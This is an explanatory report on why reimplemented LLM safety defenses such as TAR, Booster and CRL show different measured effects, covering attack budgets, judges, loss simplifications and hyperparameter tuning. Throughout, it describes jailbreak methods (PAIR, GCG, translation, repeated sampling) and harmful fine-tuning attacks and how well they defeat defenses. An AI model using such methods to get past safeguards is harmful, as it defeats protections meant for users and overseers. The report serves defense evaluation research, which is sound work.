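# How reimplementation choices change the measured effectiveness of LLM safety defenses

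## What a defense's measured effect consists of

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a working phishing page. Users can often get around that training with specially written prompts or, if they have a copy of the model, by altering it. A safety defense is any method meant to stop such attacks from producing harmful answers. Researchers usually judge a defense by how much it reduces the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. When other researchers write new code for the same defense (a reimplementation, or port), the reduction is often larger or smaller than the published one, and sometimes it disappears. The difference may come from the defense, but it may equally come from the attack, the test requests or the scoring, because all of them affect the measured reduction.

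### Defenses, attacks and judges

A training-based defense changes the model's weights. Safe Unlearning, for example, trains the model further so that it loses the ability to produce harmful answers. An inference-time defense leaves the weights unchanged and acts on the prompt, the decoding (the step-by-step choice of output words) or the finished answer. Self-Reminder, one of the simplest, surrounds the user's prompt with a reminder to answer responsibly.

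Attacks differ in what the attacker can change. A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In PAIR, a second language model rewords the request over several rounds. GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the target model's gradients to find a string of odd-looking tokens to append to the request. A tampering attack changes the model's weights or internal representations, most often by harmful fine-tuning, which briefly trains the model further on examples of harmful answers.

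A judge is the model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The crudest judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. Other judges are language models with written instructions. StrongREJECT, a widely used set of such instructions, scores refusals 0 and all other answers from 0 to 1 based on how specific and convincing they are.

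The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge scores the attacked model's answer as harmful. If an attack gets harmful answers to 41 of 50 requests, the ASR is 82%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term misleading because the rate measures the share of the attacker's goals that are met, not the share of attempts that succeed. If an attack sends 50 prompts for one request and only one works, that goal still counts as met.

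### What enters the two rates

The measured effect of a defense is the difference between two such rates, in percentage points (pp):

measured effect = undefended ASR − defended ASR

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ported CRL, a training-based defense that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts close together so that the model cannot answer them in detail. They then attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GCG. CRL lowered the attack success rate from 15% to 5%, an effect of 10 percentage points. No defense could have achieved more than 15 points in that test, because the attack succeeded only 15% of the time on the undefended model. A badly ported attack therefore makes the defended model look safe and the defense look unimportant.

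Neither rate depends on the model alone. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that turns attack papers into runnable code, expresses ASR as a function of dataset, model, judge and protocol. It compares the published rates of two attacks, 82.2% for QueryAttack and 88.0% for Past-Tense. QueryAttack was tested on GPT-4 with the AdvBench requests and Past-Tense on GPT-4o with the JailbreakBench requests, each under its own paper's protocol. Both papers name GPT-4 as the judge, but because the dataset, model and protocol differ, the 5.8 pp gap does not show that Past-Tense is the stronger attack. For defenses, it helps to split the protocol into the chat template (the special tokens and layout that mark user and assistant turns) and the attack with its budget, and to add the defense's own code as a factor.

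Most parts of an evaluation can, on their own, substantially change the measured attack success rate (ASR). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR had an ASR of 58% against Vicuna on requests written for JailbreakBench and 83% on requests taken from AdvBench, but 0% against Llama-2 on both. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran GCG against a single model using six plausible implementations that differed in template, token filter or numerical precision, and obtained rates from 47% to 85%. The choice of judge can have an even larger effect. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages, and measured an ASR of 96.0% with refusal-phrase matching and 2.7% with a language model that applied the StrongREJECT instructions. Many of the answers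 only translated the request back into English. Defense code can also vary. Hossain and colleagues point to two public versions of TAR, a defense that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, in which the simulated attacks differ in length and optimizer.

The number of attempts allowed per request changes the measured effect even when the defense stays the same. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p on every request. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^K. If a defense cuts p from 5% to 1%, its measured effect is 4 pp with one attempt per request. With 50 attempts, the undefended ASR is about 92% and the defended ASR about 39%, so the effect is 53 pp. With 500 attempts, both rates exceed 99% and the effect is less than 1 pp. The formula is only a guide, because real requests differ in difficulty and many attacks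 learn from their failures. But repeated attempts can also raise ASR substantially in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues reached an ASR of 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, by sampling 50 answers to each plain request at a high randomness setting. An earlier study, with a different judge, had reported 31% for single answers to the same requests.

### Three ways to repeat a result

Researchers use different terms for repeating an experiment. In *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024) call it dependent reproducibility when outsiders use the original code and data, independent reproducibility when they reimplement the experiment, and direct replicability when they deliberately vary the implementation. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "replicability" for writing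 one's own code and requires only qualitatively similar results. Plain descriptions are safer: rerunning the original code, rebuilding the method under the original settings, and rebuilding it under new common settings.

When someone reruns the authors' code and gets a new number, the likely causes are chance, a changed environment, or released code that never matched the paper. Chance has a larger effect than many readers expect. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports running one attack three times against the same undefended model with different random seeds. Agreement between the runs on which requests succeeded was only about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the judge scored identical answers twice, agreement was 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack's random search. Runs that disagree about individual requests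 can still have similar success rates, but small test sets make those rates imprecise too. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%. The difference between two independent rates of that kind has a margin of roughly 11 percentage points either way.

Retraining a training-based defense adds another source of randomness. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of a small neural network ended with accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. Testing the author checkpoint, the defended weights that the defense's authors released, avoids this problem. A changed environment matters most for models accessed through a company's interface. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that GCG's success on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches.

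Rebuilding a method under the original settings means writing new code but keeping the same dataset, model, attack and judge. A gap between the new and published results may come from a mistake in the port, a detail the paper left out, or a fault in the original, if the published result depended on a quirk of its code. The gap alone is not enough to identify the cause. Close agreement is possible, at least for attacks. Across 30 rebuilt attacks, Fang and colleagues found a mean gap of +0.26 percentage points, with individual gaps from −16 to +20 points.

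When a defense is tested under new shared settings, its measured effect can change without anyone having made a mistake, because the test may involve conditions its authors never considered. CRL, for example, was intended to defend against jailbreak prompts and attacks on the model's input embeddings. Hossain and colleagues tested the original CRL checkpoint, not a reimplementation, against a range of tampering attacks, mostly harmful fine-tuning. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the StrongREJECT score was 0.85 both with and without CRL. This result does not contradict the 10 pp gain against GCG, which is a jailbreak attack.

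If a researcher reimplements a paper's method and tests it only under common settings, the code and conditions change together, and nobody can tell which of them changed the result. Fang and colleagues avoid this by testing each rebuilt attack under its own paper's settings first, and only then running all 30 under a single dataset, judge and protocol.

### Why shared libraries arose, and what they cost

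A shared library is a codebase that holds many attacks, defenses and judges behind one interface. Such libraries are in demand partly because published code often doesn't run as released. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of 31 safety benchmarks, found that only 39% of their repositories ran without modification. Papers also often test on their own subset of requests. As Beyer and colleagues note, anyone who wants a fair comparison must then retrain models and reimplement or rerun every baseline.

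Several libraries now aim to spare researchers from reimplementing attacks, defenses and judges themselves. *AISafetyLab* (2025), by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, includes 13 jailbreak attacks, 16 defenses (three training-based and 13 inference-time) and seven judges. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, covers tampering attacks on models with downloadable weights. It includes ports of seven training-based defenses and searches for the most damaging attack settings for each model. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a response to what it describes as scattered and often buggy implementations, offers 12 attacks with corrected templates and token handling, plus a companion package of 13 judges.

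A library that makes defenses easier to compare can fit some of them poorly. Zhang and colleagues held the training set for all three training-based defenses to about 1,000 samples, which treats them equally but may suit one better than another. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that several defenses in their toolkit were designed with weaker attackers in mind than the ones it simulates. AdversariaLLM assumes that a defense sits inside the model's weights and does not yet directly support add-ons such as SmoothLLM, an inference-time defense that queries the model with several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. A user who wants to test SmoothLLM there has to write the missing part, which adds another reimplementation. Beyer and colleagues report that many researchers avoid toolboxes altogether because they find them inflexible or unreliable, or because the layers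 of abstraction hide what the code is doing.

### Level, direction and ranking

Whether a reimplementation confirms a defense depends on which result has to match the original. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) distinguishes an experiment's outcome from its analysis and its interpretation. For a defense, the outcome is the model's answers, the analysis is the attack success rate (ASR), and the interpretation is what the researcher concludes from it. The answers and the ASR may both change without changing the interpretation.

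People commonly draw three kinds of conclusions from a defense's measured effect. The level is the size of the effect, such as a 56 pp reduction in ASR. The direction is whether the defense lowers ASR at all. The ranking is the order of several defenses by effect. If a reimplementation finds a 30 pp reduction where the paper reported 56 pp, it reproduces the direction but not the level. Rankings can change even when every direction holds. For example, if two defenses lower ASR by 40 and 35 pp, and a new setting reduces the first effect by 10 pp without changing the second, their order reverses.

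The direction of a defense's measured effect is more stable than its level, but it can also change with the attack used. Zhang and colleagues tested their defenses on Vicuna-7B with 50 requests. SmoothLLM cut the ASR of GCG from 82% to 26%, which is the 56 pp effect in the example above. Against PAIR, the ASR rose from 64% to 82%, an effect of −18 pp. This rise amounts to nine requests, so chance may account for part of it, but a port tested only with PAIR would have led to the opposite verdict from a port tested only with GCG.

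In their results, the ranking of two defenses also depended on the attack. A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that look like improbable text, reduced GCG's ASR to 2%, while paraphrasing the prompt reduced it to 34%. Against AutoDAN, whose prompts read more naturally, the filter left the ASR at 90% and paraphrasing reduced it to 46%. Attack rankings can also reverse when the attempt budget changes. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting attack led a fiction-based one by 32 pp, but trailed it by 50 pp after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

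A judge with the same error rates on every model's answers shrinks all effects by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change, but a judge that errs more often on one defense's answers can change the level, direction and ranking. Comparing results across papers is riskier, particularly when the papers emphasize only the defended rate. For example, a defense that lowers the ASR from 90% to 40% has a larger effect than one that lowers it from 60% to 20%, but its final ASR is worse. Refusals of harmless requests further complicate the ranking. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Erase-and-Check lowered the average ASR from 61.2% to 23.1%, compared with 43.5% for SmoothLLM, but it also refused 99.6% of harmless requests, while the undefended model refused 5.2%.

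## Rebuilding a training-based defense: simplified losses and shortened training loops

A reimplementation of a training-based defense has two main parts. The loss function measures how far the model is from the desired behavior, and the training loop changes the model's weights to reduce that loss. Both are tempting to simplify, because a loss may have several separately weighted terms and some training loops run a whole simulated attack before every update. The published papers on TAR, Booster and CRL give enough detail to identify what a reimplementation might drop and, in some cases, the effect of dropping it.

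### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is meant for models whose weights anyone can download. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to stay safe even after someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. One version withholds hazardous knowledge and another keeps refusing harmful requests. Training starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, and then repeats four steps:

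1. Fine-tune the current weights on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along this attack, measure how unsafe the attacked model is, and calculate the gradient, which gives the direction of weight change that would make it safer.
3. Go back to the weights from before the attack and calculate a second gradient, on harmless data, that preserves the model's general abilities.
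4. Update the pre-attack weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients. This is the outer step.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, the objective is:

minimize over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over attacks with different data and learning rates. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model is still safe. L_retain adds the usual language-modeling loss on harmless text to the squared distance between the model's internal activations and those of a reference model. The two λs set the balance between L_TR and L_retain. The paper's equation uses the model with the initial safeguard as the reference, but its pseudocode uses the model from before that safeguard, so anyone who ports TAR from the paper alone has to pick one.

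Even the original TAR only approximates this objective. The exact gradient would have to account for how a small change in θ alters all 64 inner steps, which takes too much compute for a model with billions of parameters. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift added to θ. They calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it unchanged to the original ones, a first-order approximation. They also treat the points along one 64-step attack as separate attacks of different lengths, and calculate the loss at only some of them, for example every fourth.

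The choice of L_TR matters too. Tamirisa and colleagues had better results from maximizing entropy than from maximizing cross-entropy, the attacker's own loss. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts the harmful text, while entropy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When they maximized cross-entropy, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few inner steps, but the loss stayed low in later ones. When they maximized entropy, the simulated attacker eventually failed along the whole 64-step path. For the refusal version they used a third loss, DPO, which rewards the model for preferring refusals to harmful answers. A port that uses one loss for both versions therefore departs from the paper in at least one of them.

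Omitting TAR's initial safeguard or some of its simulated attacks also has measured effects. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity version of TAR with multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, where guessing gives 25% and the undefended model scored 70.5%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, TAR averaged 35.2%. Without the initial safeguard, the average was almost the same, 35.5%, but the model scored 47.3% before any attack instead of 28.1%. A port that skipped this stage would therefore score about the same as full TAR in a test that covered only attacked models. Training without simulated attacks that use harmless data first and harmful data afterwards raised the post-attack average from 35.2% to 44.9%.

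### Sixty-four inner steps or one

The second public version of TAR is in the codebase of T-Vaccine, another defense against harmful fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues support both versions in TamperBench and call the second TAR-V. The original's inner attacker takes 64 steps with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size to each weight. TAR-V's attacker takes one step with SGD, or plain gradient descent. Both codebases use the name TAR, and Hossain and colleagues give the inner loop as one example of "several differences" between them.

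A toy example shows the gap between one step and 64. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and the attacker wants to bring the harm loss, ½θ², to zero. With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step shrinks θ by 10%. Because the loss depends on θ squared, one step leaves 0.9² = 81% of it, and 64 steps leave 0.9^128, or about 0.00014%. A defender who needs the loss to stay above some level after one step can start 23% above that level. To withstand 64 steps, the starting loss would have to be about 720,000 times the required level. Raising the starting loss is then impractical, and in a real model the defense training would have to find weights from which the attack makes slow progress.

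The same toy example also supports using short loops. The first-order gradient is 1.1 times the exact one after one step and about 850 times the exact one after 64 steps. Only the size is wrong in this example because there is a single weight, but with many weights that shrink at different rates, the direction would be wrong too. A longer inner loop therefore simulates a more realistic attacker but gives the defender a less accurate gradient.

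Real losses are not quadratic, so the toy numbers don't measure how much protection TAR-V loses. The nearest evidence comes from Tamirisa and colleagues, who trained versions of TAR with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and attacked each with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Longer inner loops kept the attacker's loss high for longer. They did not test a one-step inner loop, and all their inner loops used AdamW.

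Hossain and colleagues used the two versions in different experiments, so their results don't settle the matter either. Their main comparison used a port of the original, which lowered the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on two other models. They used TAR-V in their experiment on tuning defenses, where scores stayed at 0.82 or more under a full-strength attack. Since the original also achieved little, the one-step loop can't be the whole reason for TAR-V's poor result. Isolating the loop's effect would require training both versions with the same loss, data and outer updates, which none of the papers discussed here does.

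One-step TAR also appears as a formula in an appendix to *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). *Booster* writes TAR's objective with one inner step to make it easier to compare with its own defense, and notes that the original takes several. A programmer who worked only from that formula would end up with something closer to TAR-V than to TAR.

### Booster: penalizing the gain from one harmful step

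Booster also simulates an attack during training, but its authors designed it around a single step. With w for the weights, the objective is:

minimize over w: f(w) + λ · [h(w) − h(w − α · ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

The first term, f, measures how badly the model predicts refusals to harmful prompts. The function h measures how badly the model predicts harmful answers, and ∇h is its gradient. The bracket is how much one harmful training step of length α would lower h, so Booster penalizes the attacker's gain from that step. TAR, by contrast, evaluates the model only after the attack.

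This difference may explain why a one-step simulation can work. Huang and colleagues attacked Llama2-7B by fine-tuning it for 2,000 steps (20 epochs on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, in batches of ten). The harmful score, which is the share of answers a moderation model flags as unsafe, was then 33.7% for the model with ordinary safety training and 8.3% for the one with Booster. The number of inner steps alone is therefore a poor guide to how strong a defense is. However, Hossain and colleagues' port of Booster gave little protection against their stronger attacks on two instruction-tuned models, where its StrongREJECT scores stayed within 0.04 of the undefended scores.

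A port might simplify the bracket in several ways:

- **Leaving it out.** Setting α to zero makes the bracket vanish, and the method becomes ordinary safety training. Huang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 31.8% in that case. Their separate run of ordinary safety training gave 33.7%, and since the two objectives are identical, the 1.9-point gap is probably chance. The rise from 8.3% to 31.8% is much larger than that, and it isolates the term's contribution in the authors' own code.
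- **Dropping the first h(w).** What remains rewards the model for a high harmful loss after the simulated step, which is close to one-step TAR with a cross-entropy loss. Huang and colleagues tried a similar term early on. The harmful loss exploded, and the model ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt.
- **Ignoring how the inner step depends on w.** The authors do this themselves, because the exact gradient requires second derivatives. For small α the shortcut costs little: the bracket is then close to α‖∇h(w)‖, a penalty on the steepness of the harmful loss, and the approximate update keeps the main part of its gradient.
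- **Dropping the division by ‖∇h(w)‖.** The simulated step then has no fixed length and shrinks wherever the harmful loss is flat. The previous shortcut also becomes less accurate, because it now discards about half of the gradient. A larger λ could make up for the lost strength, but a port that kept the published λ would train a weaker defense. The paper has no experiment on this change.
- **Using less harmful data.** Huang and colleagues used 5,000 harmful examples by default. With 50 examples the harmful score was still only 5.1%, but with 20 it jumped to 54.0%.

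Booster's pseudocode calculates both gradients of h on the same batch of harmful examples, a detail that is easy to miss. If a reimplementation draws a new batch for the second gradient, the difference between the two gradients will also reflect the difference between the batches, which could easily outweigh the effect of a small step.

### CRL: three forces in one loss

CRL, the defense that crowds harmful representations together, has no inner attacker in its basic form. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, feed the same texts to a frozen copy of the original model and to the model in training, and compare the internal representations. Write H and H′ for the old and new representations of a harmful example, B and B′ for those of a harmless one, and C for the average of all H′ in the batch. With d for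 distance, the two main parts of the loss are:

harmful part: max(0, d(H′, C) − d(H′, H) + m_h)

harmless part: max(0, d(B, B′) − d(B′, C) + m_b)

The harmful and harmless parts are both triplet losses. A triplet loss compares two distances from one point and drops to zero once their difference exceeds a margin, which is m_h for the harmful part and m_b for the harmless part. The harmful part pulls harmful representations toward their common center and away from their original positions. The harmless part holds harmless representations in place and keeps them away from that center. The full loss is a weighted sum of these two parts and a third, which keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text close to the original model's.

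Circuit breakers, an older defense, uses a simpler loss of the same family. The loss keeps harmless representations in place and pushes harmful ones until they are perpendicular to their old positions. It has no common center and no term that separates harmless from harmful representations. A port of CRL that dropped terms could end up with this simpler loss. Simko and colleagues measured roughly what would happen by training reduced versions on Llama 3 8B and attacking them with GCG and with embedding attacks, which alter the numerical form of the prompt inside the model. For the embedding attacks, they kept the most harmful of six attempts per request. The table gives attack success rates as scored by two trained judge models, HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

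| Version | Embedding attack, HarmBench | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT | GCG, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 100.0% | 90.2% | 18.8% |
| Circuit breakers (author checkpoint) | 90.2% | 29.3% | 1.4% |
| CRL without center or separation | 92.7% | 22.0% | 2.9% |
| CRL without separation | 78.0% | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| Full CRL | 65.9% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Full CRL plus adversarial examples | 75.6% | 4.9% | 0.0% |

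The common center seems to matter most. Adding it lowered the embedding attack's success rate from 22.0% to 7.3% under the StrongREJECT judge, but that is a drop from nine successes to three on only 41 requests. The value of the separation term is less clear, because adding it produced two more successes under one judge and five fewer under the other. The most reduced version is hard to reconstruct because the main text and the appendix describe differently which terms it drops, and only the main text's description fits circuit breakers.

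The last row adds a small attack module that Simko and colleagues insert between the model's layers and retrain during training, so that the defense trains on harder harmful examples. A reimplementation might well leave this module out, and Simko and colleagues report results with and without it. The module helped against the embedding attacks, as scored by the StrongREJECT judge. Against REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger relative of GCG, the version without the module did slightly better. The attack succeeded on none of 80 requests without the module and on two with it.

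Some simplifications would change CRL without changing its formula. Simko and colleagues trained with batches of 16. To save memory, a programmer might process one example at a time and add up the gradients, which is harmless for many losses. In CRL, however, the average C would then be the example itself, so d(H′, C) would always be zero and the pull toward a common center would disappear without an error message. Changing the distance function could also cause problems, because the published margins, 500 and 1,500, go with a distance that mixes Euclidean and cosine distance. Cosine distance alone never exceeds 2, so a reimplementation that used it with the same margins would never reach the point where the loss drops to zero. RepBend, a related defense without margins, illustrates the risk. According to Simko and colleagues, its distance terms can grow without limit, so whoever trains it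 has to choose the stopping point carefully.

### Defenses rerun as baselines in later papers

For the baselines in their refusal experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues used the original checkpoints of circuit breakers, RepNoise and R2D2 instead of porting the methods. RepNoise trains the model to turn its representations of harmful text into random noise, and R2D2 trains it against GCG. Using checkpoints ruled out porting errors, but the three came from different base models. After fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 84.8% for circuit breakers, 74.5% for RepNoise and 78.3% for R2D2, against 72.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without an added defense. Only the circuit-breaker figure can be compared directly with that 72.5%, because the other two checkpoints were not built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

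Huang and colleagues retrained RepNoise in their own setup using LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The harmful score was 32.1%, barely below the 33.7% of ordinary safety training. On its own, this result could be due to a poor reimplementation or unsuitable settings. The RepNoise checkpoint also performed poorly in the other paper, which makes those explanations less likely, though the two papers used different attacks and judges.

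For their knowledge experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues changed some baselines. LLMU, a method for removing knowledge from a model, normally keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself on harmless text. They replaced that term with an ordinary language-modeling loss to save memory, and report comparable performance. They also adapted two methods designed for other kinds of models, calling their versions MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR to distinguish them from the originals. MLAC, built for an older type of language model, negates the attacker's loss. Training diverged until they capped the loss, and the biosecurity version scored 50.6% after attacks, against TAR's 35.2%. SOPHON was designed for image models. Despite heavy tuning, the adapted version left a model that scored 27.2% on general-knowledge questions, close to guessing. This result is weak evidence of how well SOPHON works on the models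 it was made for, because it measures the adaptation.

### The case for simplifying

The main reason to simplify these defenses is to reduce computation. The knowledge version of TAR makes 750 outer updates, each with a 64-step attack, for a total of 48,000 simulated attack steps, while a one-step version would need 750. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80 GB GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters, and had to move part of the outer optimizer's data out of GPU memory to make room for the inner optimizer's. They list scaling to larger models as an open problem. Booster needs less computation, but computing three gradients per update still raised safety training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours. CRL with adversarial examples takes up to 12 hours on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model, and Simko and colleagues doubt that it would scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

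Stability is another reason to change the loss. The collapse that Huang and colleagues encountered and the divergence of MLAC both came from objectives that increase the loss on harmful data without limit. Capping that loss, or penalizing the attacker's gain instead, departs from the original formula but produces a model that still works.

A version that needs less computation also makes repeated runs practical, which helps a researcher tell a weak defense from an unlucky training run. Hossain and colleagues ran dozens of training trials to tune TAR-V. Doing the same with a 64-step inner loop would have taken far more computation. Their findings apply to TAR-V, but whether they carry over to the original TAR is untested.

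## Setting a defense's hyperparameters

After implementing the loss and the training loop, someone porting a defense has to choose its hyperparameters, the numbers that training does not learn. Some are common to all training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Others are specific to one method, such as Booster's step size α and penalty weight λ. Poor values can make a correctly ported defense seem ineffective. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that Booster's step size and the perturbation strength of Vaccine, a related defense, need careful tuning, and that bad values can make the defense fail or destabilize training.

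### Copying, adjusting or searching

The easiest option is to copy the paper's values. This leaves whoever reimplements the defense little room to favor one method over another, and it tests what a reader would get by following the paper. But values that suited the original setup may not suit a new model, dataset or batch size. With the AdamW optimizer, for example, one update moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so 1,000 updates at a rate of 0.00001 can move it by about 0.01. A reimplementation that keeps the rate but makes only 100 updates, because it has less data or larger batches, can move the weight only a tenth as far.

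Reimplementations often copy only some of a defense's original hyperparameters. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares its own defense against harmful fine-tuning with several others. It uses the same optimizer, learning rates and batch size for all of them, and keeps each method's specific hyperparameters fixed across experiments. For Booster, these are α = 0.1, λ = 5 and 20 epochs. This approach is simple and transparent, but a method published with a different learning rate does not run at its defaults.

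A porter can also adjust the settings until the defense works. This is reasonable because a port that has no effect even under easy conditions may be broken, and testing a broken port wouldn't show whether the method works. But the porter decides when to stop, and one who keeps adjusting until protection appears can never find that a defense doesn't work. A method that gets ten rounds of adjustment also has an advantage over one that gets two.

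Giving every defense the same search budget makes the tuning effort comparable. For example, a study can train each defense 30 times with different settings and use the best run in the comparison. This takes 30 times the compute of a single run. It may still favor some defenses, because they differ in how many hyperparameters they have and in how well the chosen ranges cover their good values.

### Two changed settings in TamperBench

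Hossain and colleagues say the seven ported defenses in their main comparison use the default settings from the original papers, but their appendix lists two exceptions. One is CTRL, which rewrites training data into text that is more predictable to the model, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. The CTRL paper used 50 training epochs, but Hossain and colleagues used 5 because 50 caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before the extra training.

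Even with only 5 epochs, CTRL reduced the Llama 3 8B models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, from about 0.40 to about 0.08. The defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept repeating an answer from the worked examples in the prompt instead of answering the question. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without CTRL's rewriting, produced the same behavior, so the rewriting is probably not the cause. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the remaining hyperparameters or the data sources may need to change. The port did offer some protection, since the StrongREJECT score after a fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.37 with CTRL and 0.58 without it.

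The other exception is SDD (self-degraded defense), which trains a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later fine-tuning on harmful data also damages the model's general abilities. Hossain and colleagues raised the learning rate 40-fold, from the paper's 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, because they found little effect at the lower rate. They then repeated an experiment from the SDD paper. Their numbers did not match exactly, but the model trained with their port resisted fine-tuning on 10 examples and lost general ability after fine-tuning on 50 or 100, as the design intends.

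The change to CTRL is easier to justify than the change to SDD. Cutting CTRL's epochs protects the model's usefulness, so a porter could defend that choice whatever its effect on the harm score. The porters chose SDD's new learning rate because it made the defense work, and that kind of adjustment can continue until a method succeeds. Comparing the port with a published experiment limits this risk, because the port then has to reproduce a pattern and not just a low score. The TamperBench results for CTRL and SDD apply to modified recipes and do not show what 50 epochs or a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would have achieved in the same comparison.

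### How the ports did under a tuned attack

TamperBench lets the attacker search over hyperparameters too. For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different attack settings, discarded any in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% relative to its score before the attack, and reported the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. The 10% limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant but too damaged to be useful. Only the embedding attack ran at fixed settings, because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

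Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro on 140 questions, which is few for a limit of a 10% relative drop. A model that scores 0.40 gets 56 of them right, so a 10% drop is between five and six questions, about the same as the standard error of the count. A defended model that starts at 0.08 has 11 correct answers and can lose only one under the same rule. If the defended model's own score is the baseline, as the wording of the rule implies, chance could rule out strong attacks on a badly damaged model and make its defense look better than it is.

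The ports of TAR and Booster achieved little against attacks chosen this way, as the previous section reported. T-Vaccine's problem was different: like CTRL, it reduced the MMLU-Pro score of the Llama 3 8B models to about 0.08. When Hossain and colleagues removed the worked examples from the prompt, the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model defended with T-Vaccine refused many ordinary test questions.

TAR also shows how much a defended model's behavior can depend on its training run. Hossain and colleagues copied their port from the original TAR code, yet the author checkpoint behaved quite differently. In their tests with StrongREJECT's trained judge, the checkpoint averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks, against 0.76 for the undefended model. It was also much less capable, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro while the other defense checkpoints scored at least 40%. The port and the checkpoint may therefore trade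 off safety and usefulness differently. A difference in judges could account for part of the gap between them, and nobody has isolated which training setting, if any, explains the rest.

### Default and tuned versions of Booster and TAR-V

To test whether better hyperparameters would have made the defenses work, Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them, Booster and TAR-V, the version of TAR with a one-step inner loop. They first found the settings that made a weakened attack most damaging to the undefended model. They then trained each defense 30 times with different hyperparameters, attacked every resulting model using those same attack settings, and looked for the lowest StrongREJECT score.

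Against the weakened attack, the score for Booster on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07, a drop that Hossain and colleagues credit to tuning. This suggests that 0.56 is the score of the default defense and not of the undefended model, although they do not say what the starting point was. If 0.56 were the undefended model's score, the 0.49 drop would be the whole effect of tuned Booster, and the share due to tuning would be unknown.

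Against a full-strength attack, the tuned versions also failed, with scores of 0.82 or more, so bad defaults are a less likely explanation for a poor result. Under a weak attack, a poor result at default settings may only show that the settings were wrong. A researcher who reported the default version of Booster under that attack would have badly underestimated the method.

That second conclusion is not final, because the TamperBench search also had limits. It scored every trial against the weakened attack, so it may have missed settings that protect less against weak attacks but more against strong ones. For Booster, it varied 12 hyperparameters in 30 runs. Testing every combination of just two values for each would take 4,096 runs, although the search software is more efficient than that because it learns from earlier runs. The search also trained Booster for only one or two epochs, whereas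 *Beyond Average Safety* trained it for 20, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which combines Booster with Vaccine, compared all its defenses at three.

Another limitation is that the search objective includes only the harm score after the attack and doesn't measure usefulness. A model that answers everything with gibberish would score perfectly, so anyone who tunes a defense this way has to check separately that the selected model still works. The 10% limit in the attack protocol can't replace that check, because it compares the attacked model with the defended one and so misses any usefulness lost to the defense itself.

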